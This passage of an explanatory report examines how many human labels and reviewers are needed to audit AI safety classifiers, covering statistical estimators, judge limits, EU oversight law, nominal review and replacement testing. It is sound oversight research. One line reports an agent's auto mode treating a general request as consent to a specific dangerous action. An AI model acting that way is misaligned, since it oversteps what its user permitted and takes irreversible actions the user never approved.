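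Each day, the 80% classifier passes 4,060 borderline outputs and 94,150 others, with 100 harmful outputs in each group. Estimating the 200 misses to within 40 either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 47,000 labels if the outputs are drawn at random. The best stratified sample takes about 33,000, with 17% of them from the borderline group, which makes up 4% of the passed outputs.

The saving is only 30% because half the misses are in the group that the classifier scores as safest. If the scores were better and 180 of the 200 misses were borderline, about 11,700 labels would be enough. Poor scores reduce the saving but don't bias the estimate, as long as the operator samples every group at random. An operator who audits only the borderline outputs assumes that the others contain no harm, and in this example would count only half the misses.

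*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) is a method for choosing which items people label to estimate how closely an AI judge's ratings follow human ones. It draws 20 candidate subsets at random and calculates how closely the judge agrees with several other models on each. People then label the subset where that agreement is most like the agreement on the whole collection. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5% across 15 datasets.

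However, the method no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. It works only if the subsets that best represent agreement between models also represent agreement between the judge and people, which is doubtful where models share blind spots. It also estimates a correlation rather than a miss rate. An operator could use it to choose between classifiers, but should not use it to certify that one meets a limit on misses.

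### Correcting the classifier's labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of automated labels with a small number of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, in *Prediction-powered inference*, published the method in *Science* in 2023. To estimate the share of outputs that are harmful, the operator averages the classifier's labels over all the traffic, then adds the average difference between the human and classifier labels on a random sample:

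estimate = classifier's average on everything + average of (human label − classifier label) on the sample

In the worked example, the classifier flags 1.79% of all outputs. Suppose people label 10,000 outputs drawn at random and find 100 harmful ones, while the classifier flags 179 of the same outputs. The difference is −0.79 percentage points, and adding it to 1.79% gives a corrected estimate of 1.00%. The human labels remove the classifier's bias, and the automated labels can reduce the random error from a small sample.

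The method works with any classifier, however bad, because the correction is based on the errors that classifier makes. But the labelled sample and the rest of the traffic must be random draws from the same population, so last quarter's human labels may not correct this quarter's classifier labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues give versions of the method for cases where only the mix of inputs changes or only the proportions of the true labels change, but a new form of attack might fit neither case.

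They tested the method on scientific problems by counting the labels needed to reach a statistically significant result:

| Problem | Human or laboratory labels alone | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Protein modifications | 799 | 316 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 449 | 189 |
| Median gene expression | 900 | 764 |
| Amazon deforestation | 35 | 21 |

The reduction in human labels ranges from 15% to 60%. Treating the predictions as true gave confidence intervals that did not contain the right answer in any problem tested.

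Simple correction can also make an estimate worse. In the worked example, the human and classifier labels differ on 1.19% of outputs, mostly because of false alarms. This difference varies more than the human labels themselves, so the operator would need about 20% more labels than if it had ignored the classifier. A tuned version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the ordinary average of the human labels. With the best weight, the tuned estimate never has more random error than the human labels alone. In the example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.44.

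### A second rate of exchange

When automated labels are abundant, the tuned method multiplies the number of human labels needed for a given precision by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the human and classifier labels. An operator that would otherwise need 10,000 human labels needs 7,500 at a correlation of 0.5, 5,100 at 0.7 and 1,900 at 0.9.

The rate of exchange calculated earlier is the number of human reviews that a better classifier replaces in catching harm. This second rate is the number of human labels it replaces in measuring how much harm there is. Both rise as the classifier improves. The operator in the example can stop reviewing for harm once recall reaches 90%, because its limit allows some misses, but it still needs labels unless the correlation is perfect.

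The two rates also reward different improvements. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for the squared correlation in terms of the base rate, recall and false-alarm rate:

r² = (recall − false-alarm rate)² × base rate × (1 − base rate) / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate))

For a classifier with 80% recall, it gives these results:

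| Base rate | False-alarm rate | Correlation | Share of labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.59 | 65% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.87 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.24 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.70 | 51% |

In the top row, raising recall from 80% to 90% would remove the need for human review to catch harm, but it would lower the share only from 65% to 58%. Cutting false alarms catches little additional harm but lowers the share to 25%. When harm is rare, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate saves almost no labels, because nearly all its flags are wrong.

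These savings apply to estimates of how much harm the traffic contains, not how much the classifier misses. The classifier's yes-or-no label is "acceptable" for every output it passes, so the label can't help separate the harmful ones from the rest. A second classifier that caught half of the 200 misses and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other passed outputs would reduce the number of human labels needed to measure those misses by about a quarter.

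The usual confidence intervals for prediction-powered estimates also rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when the sample contains only a few harmful outputs. To support a claim about a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator is safer applying the 3/n rule to a large sample in which reviewers found no harmful outputs.

### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its labels can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many the judge provides.

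The proof covers judgements with two possible values, such as safe or unsafe, and outputs drawn uniformly at random. It applies to any unbiased estimator that must estimate the judge's error rates from the same human labels. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are acceptable and a the share of outputs that the judge labels correctly. The proof requires the judge to be right at least half the time but no more often than the model, so 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b.

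Dorner and colleagues first show that no estimator of this kind can have less random error than tuned prediction-powered inference. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result on how precisely any unbiased method can estimate a quantity from given data. A judge can therefore save at most a fraction r² of the human labels, and it remains to find the largest possible r² when a ≤ b.

For fixed values of a and b, the squared correlation depends on the share of the model's bad outputs that the judge recognises. It is greatest when that share is either 0 or 1. A judge that recognises none of the bad outputs can't have an r² above 1/9. A judge that recognises all of them makes only false alarms, and the highest values come when it makes as many mistakes as the model. Then:

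r² = (2a − 1) / (2a)

This rises towards 1/2 as a approaches 1 but never reaches it.

In the worked example, suppose a judge catches all 1,000 harmful outputs but also raises 1,000 false alarms. Half of its 2,000 flags are right, and the number of human labels needed falls to 50.5% of the original. More automated labels can't reduce it further, because people still have to find out how many of the flags are wrong.

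In oversight, the limit applies when the classifier makes more mistakes than there are harmful outputs. The classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate makes 1,190 mistakes a day, compared with 1,000 harmful outputs, so the limit applies and the actual saving is 35%. This is common when harm is rare, even for classifiers with good recall.

A classifier can be highly accurate without reducing the number of human labels needed. If 1% of outputs were harmful, a classifier that flagged a random 1% would agree with the true labels on about 98% of outputs and get the overall harm rate exactly right. But the operator would need as many human labels to know that the rate was right as they would without the classifier.

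A weak judge can also reverse a ranking of stronger models. When a stronger model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge counts the answer as an error. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4, which scored 84% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They created fictitious models by correcting more and more of Claude's wrong answers, and GPT-4's labels ranked the most accurate ones lowest. They also show that in two-way classification, if a model is right on every item its judge gets right and on some others, using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a ninth.

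### What escapes the limit

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more human labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is 1 or less, the labels needed can't fall below ε/2 of the number needed without the judge. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the 80% classifier makes about 250 mistakes a day, while the model produces 1,000 harmful outputs. The minimum share is therefore about 12.5%, and the share actually needed is 25%.

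A classifier is more likely to reach that position if checking an output is much easier than producing it, or if its developer has enough data to train it for that one task. Giving it facts that the model lacked, such as the measured effects of a command, should help for the same reason. Weaker models are also easier to judge. In tests on MMLU, the possible saving in human labels exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers stood in for those of experts, the possible saving came close to half for some models but never exceeded it.

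Those tests used models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they judge, and the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's.

Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but not enough to exceed the limit at the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B saved less than half the labels when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5, and slightly more than half when it judged a model five points less accurate than itself. Dorner and colleagues proved the limit for probabilities only when using prediction-powered inference, so a different method might do better.

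Stratifying by topic could help if a judge that is weaker overall is stronger on some topics. When Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects, GPT-4 never saved more than half the labels in any subject when judging two stronger models. Claude saved more than half in six subjects when judging the weaker GPT-4. The theorem also covers cheap but unreliable human labels, so an operator who uses poorly instructed crowdworkers to save on expert labels faces the same limit as one who uses a model.

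### Relying on known error rates

An operator who already knew a classifier's error rates could escape the limit, because it would not need human labels to learn them. It could work out the harm rate from the flag rate:

harm rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example this gives (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate:

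| What the operator believes | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| Recall 80%, false-alarm rate 1% (correct) | 1.00% |
| Recall 75%, false-alarm rate 1% | 1.07% |
| Recall 80%, false-alarm rate 0.5% | 1.62% |
| Recall 80%, false-alarm rate 1.5% | 0.37% |

An error of half a point in the false-alarm rate distorts the result far more than an error of five points in recall. Shen and colleagues prove that, for the method they study, a wrong false-alarm rate likewise causes most of the bias when failures are rare, and that collecting more automated labels doesn't remove it. Recall measured on a test set is therefore unsafe to use in this calculation, and a false-alarm rate measured there is even less safe.

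One proposed compromise limits the error rates to plausible ranges. People label a small sample, and the operator uses it to calculate a range for recall and another for the false-alarm rate. The operator then finds the harm rate, recall and false-alarm rate that best fit all the human and automated labels, keeping the last two within their ranges. This introduces a small bias but reduces random error.

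In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that don't divide outputs into groups. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group's error rates separately raised the reduction to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. With a simple average of random labels, a 9% reduction would take about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction about 43% more. These savings are useful in an expensive audit, but people still have to label a sample. The method also uses the same labels to set the ranges and to make the final estimate, and the mathematical analysis doesn't cover this reuse.

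### Testing whether a model can replace a labeller

Another way to reduce the number of human labels is to let a model supply the ground truth. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for deciding when that is justified. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model and the excluded person agree with everyone else. It then calculates how often each does at least as well as the other. The model beats that person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for making several comparisons. At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets.

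The test suits research projects that need many labels of common categories, but the basic version is unsafe when harm is rare. Suppose one of the 100 outputs in the sample is harmful and the allowance is five percentage points. A model that approves everything does worse than a perfect labeller on only that output, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for data in which one label is much more common than another, and suggest a stricter pass mark for high-stakes uses. An operator would also need to add many harmful examples to the sample.

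Even then, the test uses the group's collective answer as the truth, so the model passes if it misses the same harm that people miss. Passing is therefore a reason to let a model do routine labelling, with people still labelling a random sample of it, but not to end human audits.

### When human labels are wrong or disagree

Human labels also contain errors, which can badly distort an audit when harm is rare. Suppose labellers recognise every harmful output but wrongly label 0.5% of acceptable ones harmful. In a day's traffic they would label 1,495 outputs harmful, including 495 that are acceptable. A perfect classifier would flag only the 1,000 harmful outputs, so its measured recall would be 67%. The same labellers would report about 690 misses among the outputs that the 80% classifier passes, when the true number is 200.

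Reading every output labelled harmful a second time would fix most of this with little extra work. An audit of 30,000 acceptable outputs would produce only about 150 false reports to reread. Harm that the labellers overlook takes more work to find, because it could be anywhere among the other 29,850 outputs. An operator can estimate how much they overlook by planting known harmful outputs or having a second person read a random part of the clean sample, though planted examples may be easier to spot than the harm labellers actually miss.

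Labellers sometimes disagree about what counts as a good or harmful output. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates between human annotators of 66% and 63% on two well-known collections of judgements about chatbot answers. Their own consistency test found that about a third of people's judgements on complex questions were inconsistent. All these tasks asked which of two answers was better, and people may agree more often on whether an output breaks a clear rule. Careful judgement is also slow. Graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two similar answers, and at that speed 30,000 labels would take 5,200 hours.

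The measured error rate can also depend on who does the labelling. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, describe earlier research that found strong disagreement between labellers familiar with gang-related activity and those who were not. They also cite work that found labellers' demographics influenced their hate speech labels. Adding more labellers with the same background would make the average more stable but would not correct a misunderstanding they share.

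An operator can show how much the disagreement matters by calculating the miss rate in more than one way. Suppose three people label each of 10,000 outputs that the classifier passed. All three call 12 outputs harmful, two of the three call another 8 harmful, and only one calls a further 15 harmful. The estimated miss rate is 0.12% if the operator requires unanimity, 0.20% by majority vote and 0.35% if one objection is enough. In the worked example, these rates correspond to about 118, 196 and 344 misses a day. All three estimates are above the limit of 100, so the operator can conclude, without settling the disagreement, that the classifier probably misses too much. However, the lowest estimate is close enough to the limit that the difference could be due to chance. If the estimates fell on both sides of the limit, a larger sample would not help, because the result would depend on which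 definition of harm the operator had chosen.

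## Decisions that must stay with a person

Which definition of harm to use is a choice, so an operator can't settle it by collecting more labels. A person may also be needed because the law requires one or because people judge better than today's classifiers. A better classifier could remove only the last of these reasons.

### Answers that depend on someone's choice

One test of whether a decision belongs to a person is whether the correct answer would change if that person changed their mind. A classifier can correctly judge whether a command deletes a production database, because that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, but whether the deletion is permitted depends on the user. A classifier that predicted users' answers to 100,000 permission requests with 99% accuracy would get about 1,000 wrong. Even in the 99,000 cases it got right, the user wouldn't have given the answer themselves.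 Auto mode made a related mistake when it treated a general request as consent to a specific dangerous action.

People often act on presumed consent. A colleague who fixes a typo in a shared document, for example, rarely asks first. Predicting the user's answer can reasonably replace asking when the user would notice a mistake and could easily undo it, but not when the action is irreversible, because the user can no longer decide whether it happens.

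Users can keep the decision without being asked before every action. A user can decide once that an agent may delete files only in a temporary folder, and a classifier can then enforce that rule thousands of times. But the user has to understand what the rule permits. The OpenAI users who allowed every command beginning with "python" approved far more than most of them probably realised.

A person must also decide what a policy should forbid. A model can draft a rule, find contradictions in it and predict which outputs it would block, but someone responsible for the service has to adopt it. This matters for practical as well as moral reasons, because if an operator lets the classifier's behaviour define the policy, every label becomes correct by definition and the operator can no longer measure errors.

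Severity is only partly a matter of fact. A model might estimate quite well what it costs to restore a deleted database, but weighing one leaked medical record against a thousand delayed replies takes a value judgment. That judgment can change how much human review is needed. In the worked example, an operator that puts the cost of a harmful output at $100,000 instead of $500 should review everything the classifier passes, not just the borderline outputs. A classifier can apply either figure consistently, but it can't determine which one the operator ought to use.

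### Claims that people judge better

The belief that people judge better than classifiers is often untested. It was false for Anthropic's testers, but true for Google DeepMind's raters on the sentences where its AI had the lowest confidence. An operator that relies on this belief therefore needs to compare its own reviewers and classifier on its own task, and repeat the comparison when any of these changes.

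Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes dividing government decisions between people and algorithms according to how much discretion each decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |
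| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

Green defends human discretion partly on the grounds that algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances. He was writing in 2021 about tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants. A language model can read the details of an unusual case, so that part of his argument is now weaker. He also argues that some decisions involve conflicting goals, which someone has to balance in each case. More accurate predictions don't remove the need to make that choice.

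### What three EU laws require

A legal duty to involve a person applies even if the classifier is more accurate. The wording of the duty determines how much human work it requires, and the main EU provisions vary widely on this.

| Provision | What a person must be able to do | Can one person cover many cases? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand and monitor the system, interpret and override its output, and stop it | Yes, but two people must confirm each remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it |
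| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or intervene on request where certain exceptions allow automation | Yes, but someone must consider each decision or request |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Supervise decisions on users' complaints | Yes, the text sets no ratio of staff to complaints |

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people responsible must be able to notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article doesn't require a person to approve every output. An operator could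 therefore plausibly combine automated checks of everything with human review of selected cases.

An organisation using remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Where the rule applies, human work grows in proportion to the number of matches acted on, however accurate the system is. Acting on 1,000 matches a day takes at least 2,000 confirmations.

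Neither duty applies yet. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Annex III includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Article 14 will probably cover a chatbot that ranks job applicants but may never cover a general-purpose one.

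Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit would have such effects, but blocking a single chatbot reply rarely will. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side and contest the result, so the human workload grows with the number of people who ask.

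The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed that the article no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped the proposal. An operator who depends on the exact wording should check the version in force.

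Under Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, online platforms must decide complaints about their decisions, such as the removal of a post, "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely" by automated means (text as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A classifier can therefore make the original decision alone, but a person must be involved if someone complains.

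Under a complaints rule, the way to save human hours is to reduce false alarms. Suppose the worked example were a platform under this rule, with a classifier that wrongly blocks 990 outputs a day and rightly blocks 800. If a tenth of the people wrongly blocked and a twentieth of those rightly blocked complain, staff receive 139 complaints a day, which take about 23 hours to review at ten minutes each. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would reduce that to about 7.5 hours. Better recall would slightly increase the hours, because the classifier would block more people.

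### When required review is only nominal

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He objects that nearly all the evidence shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.

Rules against solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade because, read literally, they let an agency avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves whatever the algorithm recommends. European data-protection authorities have said that token human involvement doesn't count, and UK law now includes a test of "meaningful human involvement". According to the version of Article 22A published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one factor in that test is the extent of profiling, the automated assessment of a person's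 characteristics. But Green found that none of the policies calling for meaningful oversight gave a standard for recognising it.

Frequent agreement with an algorithm is a poor test for careless review when the algorithm is usually right, though some guidance treats it as a warning sign. In the worked example, a perfect reviewer would reverse only 1.2% of the classifier's labels, and a careless reviewer could match that rate by reversing labels at random.

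Letting people override an algorithm doesn't guarantee better decisions. Green cites evidence that police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. But in one evaluation, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

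Agencies also contradict themselves when they adopt a system because it outperforms people and then ask people to supervise it. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Green finds a similar problem in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, but upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without them. If the scores can't change any sentence, judges have no reason to use them.

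The more serious charge is that requiring human review shifts blame onto the reviewers. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system. The people who had chosen it could present human oversight as the safeguard, then blame the officers when it failed.

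The same thing could happen in output review. In the flag-then-review example, 360 harmful outputs get through each day. Reviewers mistakenly release 160 of them but never see the other 200, because the classifier doesn't flag them. An operator that blames "human error" for all 360 is hiding the effect of its choice of classifier.

### Authority, time, competence and measurement

Human review still doesn't have to be nominal. Supporters of the requirement can reply that Green's examples mostly show bad review, and that the law should demand better conditions. The AI Act partly does so. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act otherwise leaves them free to organise their own staff. According to IAPP, an association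 of privacy professionals, many organisations point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

An organization chart can show who has formal authority, but not whether a reviewer can stop a release without a manager's permission, or what happens to a reviewer who stops one wrongly. The judges' record suggests that authority isn't sufficient, but without it the other conditions hardly matter.

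Whether reviewers have enough time is easier to check, because it can be calculated. The flags in the worked example need about ten reviewers. If the operator employs three, each flag gets 36 seconds. Even if those reviewers are well trained and free to overrule the classifier, their review would be nominal for any output that takes two minutes to understand. Article 26 doesn't mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it.

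Making sure reviewers are competent is harder. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations can worsen the bias by increasing trust in wrong recommendations, and Google DeepMind found something similar when it showed raters its AI's full reasoning. Green is more hopeful about asking people for a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's. This is simple to try in output review, since the screen only has to hide the classifier's label until the reviewer has chosen one.

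The strongest reply is to measure whether reviewers succeed. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency must show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency would test members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then the officials who would use the tool. It would publish its case, seek approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring overrides after adoption. When Green wrote, no policy he had found required testing people and the algorithm together. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't set an error rate for reviewers.

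The law may then require a reviewer who adds very little. Suppose either the classifier or the reviewer can block an output, the classifier has 80% recall, and the reviewer reads everything. If the reviewer catches 80% of the classifier's misses, total recall is 96%. If the reviewer catches only 5.2%, like Anthropic's testers, total recall is 81%. The operator must still employ the reviewer, but should plan for 81% recall and look for other safeguards to cover the rest.

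Measurement doesn't resolve all of Green's objections. Accurate review could make it easier to defend a surveillance system that nobody should run. Those in charge and the public they answer to should decide whether to run it, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't make that decision for them.

### The account OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company told 1130 NewsRadio, a Canadian station, that it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered telling the police.

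O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the process in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account, but they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral.

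| Question | Who or what answered it | Could a classifier answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this account need a person's attention? | Automated system | Yes, and it did |
| Did the user break the rules? | Staff | In principle, if the rules are clear |
| How likely is real violence? | Staff | It could estimate this, with accuracy that is hard to test because attacks are rare |
| How much risk justifies telling the police? | OpenAI's referral criteria | No, someone has to weigh privacy against safety |

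The classifier brought the account to someone's attention, so higher recall would not have changed what happened next. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria, so the decision depended largely on where the company had set the threshold. But O'Leary wrote this after the attack, when the right answer seemed obvious, and it doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the killings.

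A lower threshold has drawbacks too. CGTN (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge, a technology news site, that the company tries to balance privacy with public safety and avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose staff review 10,000 accounts a year, five of which belong to people who will commit serious violence. Strict criteria produce 20 referrals and identify one of the five. Looser criteria produce 500 referrals and identify four. With the looser criteria, staff identify three more future attackers but also give police the names of 477 more people who would not have committed serious violence, or 159 for each additional attacker identified. A good model could improve those numbers, but neither it nor an employee told only to apply the criteria could determine whether 159 is too many.

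OpenAI's changes came in two stages. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary says that the company worked with specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to revise its criteria "several months" earlier, apparently before the attack. OpenAI no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. These changes affect both the threshold and the expertise of the people applying it. An operator that revises such criteria can also apply them to closed cases, but O'Leary does not say in the letter that OpenAI did so.

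After meeting Canadian ministers, the company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, direct users in distress to local help, keep working on the referral criteria with the government and experts, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police, DW reported.

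OpenAI also promised to get better at recognising banned users who return. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had released her name. Better judgement among the reviewers could not have corrected this failure of detection, because nobody had connected the account to the ban.

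Keeping decisions like these with people need not cost much, because there are few of them. If the service in the worked example sent ten cases a day to two specialists, who each spent an hour on every case at $150 an hour, it would pay $3,000 a day, or about 5% of the cost of its cheapest mix of classifier and reviewers. A better classifier would not reduce this work and would probably add to it by finding more such cases.

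## Testing a replacement before and after it is made

Most review doesn't involve decisions of this kind. Reviewers read ordinary outputs and apply a rule, and an operator can reasonably give that work to a classifier that does it nearly as well. Finding out whether it does takes six steps:

1. Fix the standard, including the largest worsening that is acceptable.
2. Run the current and the proposed arrangement on the same outputs, with known harmful ones planted among them.
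3. Compare the cases on which the two disagree.
4. Introduce the new arrangement in stages.
5. Keep auditing it.
6. Bring reviewers back if the results cross limits set before the rollout.

### The largest acceptable worsening

Suppose the operator in the worked example uses the classifier with 85% recall and has reviewers read 58,333 outputs a day. This is more than the 10% limit requires, so only about 8% of harmful outputs should get through. The classifier and reviewers together cost $73,333 a day. A developer offers another classifier for $60,000 a day and claims 91% recall. The operator wants to know whether it can switch and stop reviewing.

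Switching would save $13,333 a day. If each missed harmful output costs $500, about 27 extra misses a day would cancel the saving. But the operator now misses 80 a day and has a limit of 100, so it can accept only 20 more. The miss rate can therefore rise by at most 20 in 1,000, or two percentage points, a limit statisticians call the non-inferiority margin.

The operator has to choose the margin before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the classifier already meets. It also has to keep the fixed limit. If each new arrangement only had to come within two points of the last, five replacements could add ten points to the miss rate without any of them failing. Grave harms and false alarms each need their own margin.

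### Running both on the same outputs

The new classifier can label live traffic while the current arrangement still makes every decision. Reviewers should not see its labels. When the two arrangements disagree, careful labellers can settle the case without knowing which one gave which answer. This shows how many acceptable outputs the new classifier would block, but it is a slow way to compare how many harmful outputs each arrangement misses. If 1% of outputs are harmful, finding 1,000 harmful ones means carefully reading about 100,000 outputs.

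Planting cases is quicker. The operator mixes outputs it already knows to be harmful into the traffic, as Anthropic did when it showed its testers a dangerous command in place of the real one. Good sources are misses found in earlier audits, past incidents and new cases written by people who have not seen the classifier. Blocking or releasing a planted case must have no real effect, and reviewers must not be able to recognise it as planted.

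Twenty planted cases a day come to 600 in a month, enough to measure reviewers' recall to within about three percentage points. However, reviewers who read only what the 85% classifier passes would see about 90 real harmful outputs a day among the 58,333 they read. Adding 20 planted cases would make harmful outputs noticeably more common, which may make the reviewers more alert than usual. Planted cases also cover only the harms that someone thought to include, so they don't replace a random audit sample.

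### Two tests for paired results

Suppose the operator runs both arrangements on 1,000 planted harmful outputs:

| | New classifier caught it | New classifier missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement caught it | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Current arrangement missed it | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 70 cases on which the arrangements disagree. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

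(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 1.43

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The result here is well below that, so the test finds no significant difference. This does not show that the new classifier is just as good, because a small enough test will almost never find a significant difference, however bad the classifier.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the replacement. It treats the new arrangement as unacceptably worse until the data rule that out. The new classifier's miss rate is one point higher (9% compared with 8%), and the standard error of that difference is:

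√(40 + 30 − (40 − 30)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.84 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.6 points better to 2.6 points worse. Because 2.6 is more than the two-point margin, the operator has not shown that the new classifier is good enough. If a test of about 2,700 harmful outputs gave the same proportions, the interval would end just below two points worse and the classifier would pass.

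Testing both arrangements on the same outputs saves a lot of work. With a separate set of 1,000 outputs for each arrangement, the margin of error would be 2.4 points instead of 1.6, and each set would need to be about 2.2 times as large to bring it back to 1.6.

The operator should then read the 40 harmful outputs that only the current arrangement caught. If most of them are in one language or involve one serious kind of harm, the operator can keep reviewers for that language or harm and replace them elsewhere, even if the new classifier passes overall.

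### The Swedish mammography trial

Medical researchers have tested this kind of replacement on a large scale. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated using AI as one of the two readers on 275,900 stored cases. Accuracy was no worse and human workload fell by 30% to 45%, even though the share of cases needing someone to settle a disagreement rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

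The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a paired trial called ScreenTrustCAD. A radiologist and AI together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (interval 0.93 to 1.04). Both met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

Paired tests compare what each arrangement would have decided, but they can't show what happens to people after the decision. To study that, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores,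 and when a score was 8 or higher, they also saw marks on suspicious areas. They made every final decision.

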